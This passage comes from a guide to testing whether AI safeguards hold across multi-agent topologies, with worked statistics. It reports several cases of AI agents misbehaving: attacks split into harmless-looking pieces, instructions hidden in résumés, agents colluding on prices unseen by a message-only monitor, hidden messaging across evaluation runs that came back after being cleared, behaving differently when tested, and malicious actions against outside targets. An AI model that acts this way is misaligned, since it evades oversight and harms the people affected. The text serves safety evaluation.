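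The results for each version should include both the number of unauthorised disclosures and the share the filter stopped, since rewiring can change one without the other. They should also include how many authorised disclosures arrived intact. Otherwise, a filter that deletes everything would get a perfect score, even though the compliance agent could no longer arrange the applicant's break.

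## Comparing the results and stating how far they hold

The tests give the evaluator an attack success rate for each topology with the safeguard on and with it off. The evaluator then decides whether the safeguard transferred and which systems that conclusion covers.

### A riskier topology or a weaker safeguard

Suppose the employer runs the same 100 hidden-instruction attacks against a star and a chain, with and without a message filter. The results here are invented.

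| | Star | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success without the filter | 31% | 16% |
| Attack success with the filter | 10% | 14% |
| Reduction | 21 points | 2 points |
| Share of successful attacks removed | 68% | 12.5% |

Comparing the protected runs with the unprotected ones shows that the filter removes two thirds of successful attacks in the star but almost none in the chain. Without the filter, the star is the riskier topology. An evaluator who tested only the protected systems would miss this. Their attack success rates are 10% and 14%, and the 95% interval for the gap is −5 to 13 points, so the filter would seem to work about equally well in both.

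The evidence of failed transfer is the difference between the two reductions, 21 − 2 = 19 points. Its uncertainty comes from all four rates. A rate p from n independent runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the four variances, here 7.5 points, and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives an interval of 4 to 34 points. The interval excludes zero, so the filter probably works less well in the chain.

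Comparing reductions in percentage points can be misleading when the topologies start from different rates. The chain's attack success rate started at 16%, so it could not have fallen by more than 16 points. With the filter, the rate is 32% of its original level in the star and 88% in the chain. The chain's figure is 2.7 times the star's, with an interval of 1.1 to 6.9, so the reduction is larger in the star by both measures.

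Relative and absolute reductions can lead to different conclusions. If the filter cut the attack success rate from 30% to 10% in the star and from 15% to 5% in the chain, it would stop two thirds of successful attacks in both, but the drop would be 20 points in the star and 10 in the chain. The drop is smaller in the chain because fewer attacks succeed there without the filter, so it doesn't mean the filter is weaker. The relative reduction is better for judging whether the filter still works, and the difference in points shows how much harm it prevents. The evaluator should choose the main measure before seeing the results.

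### How certain the published differences are

The same arithmetic applies to the refusal tests by Hagag and colleagues, in which the ranking of the star and the chain reversed between browser and code tasks. The table shows the differences in completed harmful tasks for GPT-4o, with all runs treated as independent.

| Tasks | Comparison | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
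| Browser (100) | Star minus chain | 15 points | 3 to 27 |
| Code (160) | Chain minus star | 25 points | 15 to 35 |
| Desktop (44) | Chain minus star | 7 points | −7 to 21 |

The desktop results do not establish which topology is safer, because the interval for the difference includes zero. The interval also includes a gap of 21 points, so the results do not show that the two topologies are equally safe. At the same rates, excluding zero would require about 180 tasks in each topology.

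The browser result is weaker after correcting for the number of comparisons. Comparing three topologies in pairs on three benchmarks gives nine comparisons, each with its own chance of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% allowance for false positives by the number of comparisons. This widens the browser interval to between −1 and 31 points, which includes zero. The code interval becomes 11 to 39 points, still well above zero. The gap between star and chain therefore clearly depends on the kind of task, but the evidence that the star is worse in the browser is weaker than the evidence that the chain is worse at code.

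Comparing more configurations produces more false positives. The 13 configurations in the study form 78 pairs on each benchmark, or 234 in all. Even if architecture made no difference, about 12 pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. An evaluator making a claim about one pair should name the pair in advance or confirm the result on new tasks.

### Using the same tasks in every topology

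Treating the runs as independent ignores useful information when the same tasks run in every topology. Some attacks succeed almost anywhere and others almost nowhere, and neither kind helps to tell two topologies apart. McNemar's test uses only the tasks on which the two disagree. If b attacks succeed only in the star and c only in the chain, the statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When b + c is small, an exact version of the test is better, which calculates how often a fair coin would split the disagreements at least this unevenly.

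The totals alone are sometimes enough to show whether a difference is significant. In the browser tests, the star completed 31 harmful tasks and the chain 16, so b − c is 15. The number of disagreements is between 15, if the star completed every task the chain did, and 47, if they completed none of the same tasks. The statistic is therefore between 4.8 and 15, which is above the threshold in either case. For the code tasks it is between 16.7 and 40, also above the threshold. For the desktop tasks it is at most 3.0, which is below the threshold, so that ranking would not be established however the completed tasks overlapped.

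To compare the filter's effect in the star and chain topologies, the evaluator can score each task in each topology: 1 if the attack succeeds only without the filter, −1 if it succeeds only with the filter, and 0 if the filter doesn't change the outcome. The evaluator then subtracts each task's chain score from its star score. The average of these differences is the reduction in attack success rate in the star minus the reduction in the chain. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n, where n is the number of tasks.

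In the invented example, suppose the filter stops 21 attacks in the star and 5 in the chain, while 3 other attacks in the chain happen to succeed only when the filter is on. If these are 29 different tasks, the filter does better in the star on 24 tasks, better in the chain on 5, and equally well in both on the other 71. The average difference is still 19 points, but the interval narrows from 4–34 points to 9–29.

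With more than two topologies, Cochran's Q tests whether any of them differ:

Q = (k − 1)(kΣG² − N²) / (kN − ΣL²)

Here k is the number of topologies, G is the number of successful attacks in each topology, L is the number of topologies in which each attack succeeded, and N is the total number of successes. Suppose the employer adds a fully connected system, and attacks on the protected systems succeed 10, 14 and 24 times out of 100. If 6 attacks succeed in all three topologies, 8 in two and 14 in one, Q is 14.2. This is above 5.99, the threshold for three topologies, so the success rate in at least one topology differs from the others. McNemar's test on each pair, corrected for the number of pairs, can then show which topologies differ.

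Neither test can distinguish a riskier topology from a weaker safeguard when applied only to protected runs. The scores for each task make this distinction possible because they include the unprotected runs.

Developers already use paired designs to compare models. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), two models each wrote the next turn of the same 54,218 past coding conversations. Serious misbehaviour was rare, with 73 flags for the older model and 34 for the newer one. McNemar's statistic is at least 14 however many conversations were flagged for both models, so the difference is well established. Rewiring agents changes the messages they exchange, so an evaluator testing different connections can't hold a whole conversation fixed, but can hold the starting task fixed.

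Showing that a safeguard transfers takes more data than showing that it doesn't. The evaluator must first decide how large a difference would matter, perhaps 10 points, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. If results vary as much as in the invented example, 100 tasks give an interval of about 10 points either way, so only a measured difference close to zero could pass. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 390 tasks.

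### Runs that influence one another

All these calculations depend on counting independent observations correctly. Running 100 tasks five times each counts as 100 observations, not 500, so the evaluator should average each task's five runs before calculating the interval.

The agents within a run don't count separately either. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a software project in which 18 of 30 agents, all started at once on the same model, gave their branch of the code the same name. If all five hiring agents misread the same résumé, the evaluator should count the five errors as one failure.

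Agents in separate runs can also communicate with each other. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson) describes tests at the UK AI Security Institute in which instances of Claude Mythos 5 coordinated across evaluation runs through public code repositories. In another incident, OpenAI's agents used file names in an internal package manager as a message board. OpenAI cleared the board without detecting it, and the agents later set it up again. An evaluator should give every run fresh storage and accounts, and search the logs for text that came from another run.

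A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In the coding comparison, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for the older model. When OpenAI repeated the comparison on tasks where neither model showed signs of awareness, serious flags fell by 57%, compared with 53% in the original comparison. The same check would be useful when comparing topologies, because a hub that reads the whole scenario may have more clues that the scenario is artificial than a specialist with one small assignment. This could make the star topology look safer in a test than in use.

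### Averages and metrics that hide a failure

The filter in the invented example reduces attack success by an average of 11.5 points across the two topologies, but this average is not a good estimate of its effect in either one.

Pooling different kinds of task can also mislead. Over all 304 harmful tasks in the refusal study, GPT-4o completed 30% in the chain, 21% in the star and 15% in the mesh. These totals mostly reflect the code tasks, which make up more than half of the set. A developer of a browser system who relied on the totals would choose the star over the chain, although the star completed nearly twice as many harmful browser tasks.

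Even a result from a single topology can hide a failure if the metric is badly chosen. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's tests, the leakage measure stayed flat while private facts reached new agents. Anthropic found another case in swarms of agents that built a computer game together. Some newer models merged most of their code changes because they hardly worked on the same files and had little to coordinate. Their high merge rate looks like good coordination, but the researchers noticed the problem because they also measured how much code the agents shared.

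Raw totals also need careful comparison. In a search for software vulnerabilities, a coordinated swarm found 266 and independent agents found 21. But the swarm used about four times as many tokens. The independent agents were also told to look in the core code, while about half of the swarm's findings came from outside it. Within the same code, the two methods found similar numbers of vulnerabilities per token.

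An average per attempt understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. On OpenAI's automated tests of prompt injection through outside content, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts. If attempts were independent, at least one of 100 would still succeed 19% of the time. Topology can change this risk by changing how many agents read untrusted material. One agent that reads a hostile web page faces one attempt, while 20 independent readings across a team would raise the risk from 0.2% to about 4%. For attacks that unfold over several turns, OpenAI reports a worst-case measure, in which the model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt within the attacker's budget. An evaluator could plot this measure against the attacker's budget for each topology.

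The report on a safeguard should give the result for the worst plausible topology beside the result for the deployed one. A topology is plausible if the system could take it, for example in a version planned for next month, when a specialist is unavailable, or when an attacker steers the work onto a different path. An employer whose software can't connect all the agents to one another doesn't need to report the fully connected result.

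The highest attack success rate measured across several topologies tends to overstate the true rate for that topology. If four topologies all had a true rate of 12%, the highest rate measured on 100 tasks each would average about 15%. The evaluator can correct this by rerunning the worst-scoring topology on new tasks and reporting the second result.

### Which evaluations should vary the topology

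**Misuse tests need several topologies when a developer sells a model for orchestration,** because the developer can't know how customers will connect it. Anderson describes how a hacking group called GTG-1002 used Claude to split a cyber-espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces, which other Claude agents then carried out. A refusal test that gives one agent the whole request would not have covered this. The developer should test the model as both coordinator and specialist, since customers may use it in either role alongside another company's model.

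Monitors also need to be tested in more than one arrangement, and the evaluator should vary shared resources as well as message links. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game, where each was supposed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on price floors by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through the public listings, so a monitor that read only messages would have missed the coordination. Anderson adds that the monitor should be a different model from the agents, ideally from another family, because copies of one model may go wrong together. An evaluator can test this by changing the monitor's model while keeping the topology fixed.

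Privacy tests belong in this group because a new agent is a new recipient, even when nobody changes the filter.

In fault-injection tests, the evidence a non-faulty agent can compare depends on how the agents are connected. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout. Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85% as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The deciding agent was in effect the hub of a star network. In a chain, it might receive only one scout's summary and have no contradiction to notice, so Mythos 5's good result may not hold there.

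Debate used as oversight has the opposite problem, since an agent may hold the decisive evidence without changing the group's decision. Anthropic gave groups of four agents choices such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each fact that favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of the other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. An evaluator should therefore vary who holds the decisive facts as well as who can message whom, because a debate that works when every agent has all the facts may fail when each has only some of them.

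### When one topology is enough

Testing one topology is enough when the employer wants to know about a fixed deployment and tests it exactly as it runs. The code has to fix the route, and the test has to use the same models, prompts, tools and memory as the deployment. If the agents choose which agents to call, the topology isn't fixed, and the evaluator should sample the routes that appear in the logs.

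It can also be enough for a check on an action that every version shares, such as the guardrail on the rejection letter. The evaluator still has to confirm that the guardrail runs in each version, but only has to repeat the full accuracy test if the letters change.

The result stops covering the system when something important changes, and several such changes leave the diagram of agents and links looking the same.

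| Change | Evidence that it can matter | What to rerun first |
|---|---|---|
| New agent, link or shared file | Facts reached added agents in every larger system (Ogundoyin and Ikram) | The map of messages, then privacy and monitor tests |
| New framework or version | Leak rates differed about 150-fold between frameworks (Ogundoyin and Ikram) | A marker test of every guardrail, then privacy tests |
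| New model in any role | Some models resisted splitting and others didn't (Hagag and colleagues) | Misuse tests and fault injection |
| Roles or tools divided differently | Completed harm ranged from 3% to 38% within one topology (Hagag and colleagues) | Misuse tests |
| New instructions | Naming the limits cut harmful actions from 12% to 0.4% (OpenAI) | Misuse tests |
| New kind of task | The star and the chain changed places (Hagag and colleagues) | The whole comparison |

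The evidence on instructions comes from tests in which the UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises with simulated tools. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, the model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The difference is about 12 percentage points, with an interval of 9 to 15. The model and its connections were the same in both sets of runs.

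Changes to memory also call for a retest, though the evidence is weaker. Hagag and colleagues found that full shared memory raised the rate of completed harm on browser tasks from 35% to 45% for Llama 70B, while the rate for GPT-5.4 fell from 3% to 1%. Even the larger change has an interval that includes zero (about −4 to 24 points). Changing the aggregation rule, the number of rounds or the alarm threshold calls for a retest as well, because each can change the result directly.

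A full retest after every software update would be expensive, so the employer could keep a small set of attacks for routine use. Suppose 10% of attacks succeeded in the last full test, and the employer runs 50 attacks after each update and repeats the full test if 10 or more succeed. If nothing had changed, the employer would repeat the full test needlessly about 2% of the time. The small set would detect a rise in the success rate to 30% about 96% of the time, but a rise to 20% only 56% of the time, so it can reliably detect only large declines in the safeguards.

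### What developers test now

Developers have begun to test how agents interact, but the tests they describe rarely vary how the agents are connected. On 26 August 2026, Anderson wrote that system cards, developers' reports on a model's safety tests, had almost no multi-agent evaluations. The exceptions were some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5 and a business simulation called Vending Bench Arena. Anthropic's summary of its Opus 5 tests likewise lists multi-agent orchestration under capabilities.

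A week later, OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card, with a section on unintended communication between agents. In one test, a hacking exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning included speculation about contacting other agents in 43% of sampled runs, compared with under 4% for Astra. In the other test, an agent with a browsing task could find a simulated message board whose posts urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%, compared with 27% and 0% for Astra.

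Both tests measure whether an agent seeks out or obeys others when it should be working alone, not whether a safeguard still works when the agents are connected differently. OpenAI also notes that neither test measures how readily agents in Codex, its coding system, contact other agents working for the same user, although staff had noticed this behaviour in internal testing. That situation is close to an ordinary deployment with several agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) lists a test called "Don't Help Peer" among its contents, and the name suggests that it also tests how agents treat each other.

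OpenAI describes the UK AI Security Institute's work on GPT-6 Astra as covering attacks on outside software and sabotage of safety research, and mentions no comparison of different ways of connecting agents.

Anthropic's August research comes closer, but it does not compare any safeguard across a star, a chain and a mesh. In the game-building experiment, the researchers varied the number of agents from 10 to 80 and tried three prompts, one of which made one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The prompts made little difference to the games, which were all poor. But every swarm kept the same shared forum and code repository, so the hierarchy existed only in the instructions. Elsewhere, researchers at Anthropic compared teams with single agents, found that the teams' solutions were less ethical but more effective, and called for alignment research to look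 beyond single agents.

A safeguard result in a system card covers only the arrangement of agents that the developer describes. If the card doesn't mention other arrangements, readers can't conclude either that the developer tested them and found no difference or that the safeguard fails in them. Buyers who plan to use a different arrangement need to ask for evidence of whether the safeguard works there, or test it themselves.

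### A statement of what the test covers

The employer can prevent the same uncertainty by publishing the limits with the result. For the invented filter test, the statement might read as follows.

> We tested version 2 of the message filter, at an alarm threshold of 0.5, on five hiring agents that all ran the same model. We hid instructions in 100 résumés and ran each one through a star, the topology we use, and a chain, the worst of the alternatives we are considering. The roles, prompts and tools were the same in both, and the hiring agent made the final decision. In the star, the filter cut attack success from 31% to 10%, a reduction of 21 points (95% interval 13 to 29). In the chain, it cut attack success from 16% to 14%, a reduction of 2 points (−4 to 8). The reduction was 19 points smaller in the chain (9 to 29). The filter stopped 3 of 100 harmless applications in the star and 2 in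 the chain. These results support using the filter against instructions hidden in résumés in the star, but not in the chain. We did not test compromised agents, collusion, leaks of private information, or attackers who know how the filter works. We will repeat the test if we change the models, prompts, roles, tools, memory, links, decision rule or framework.
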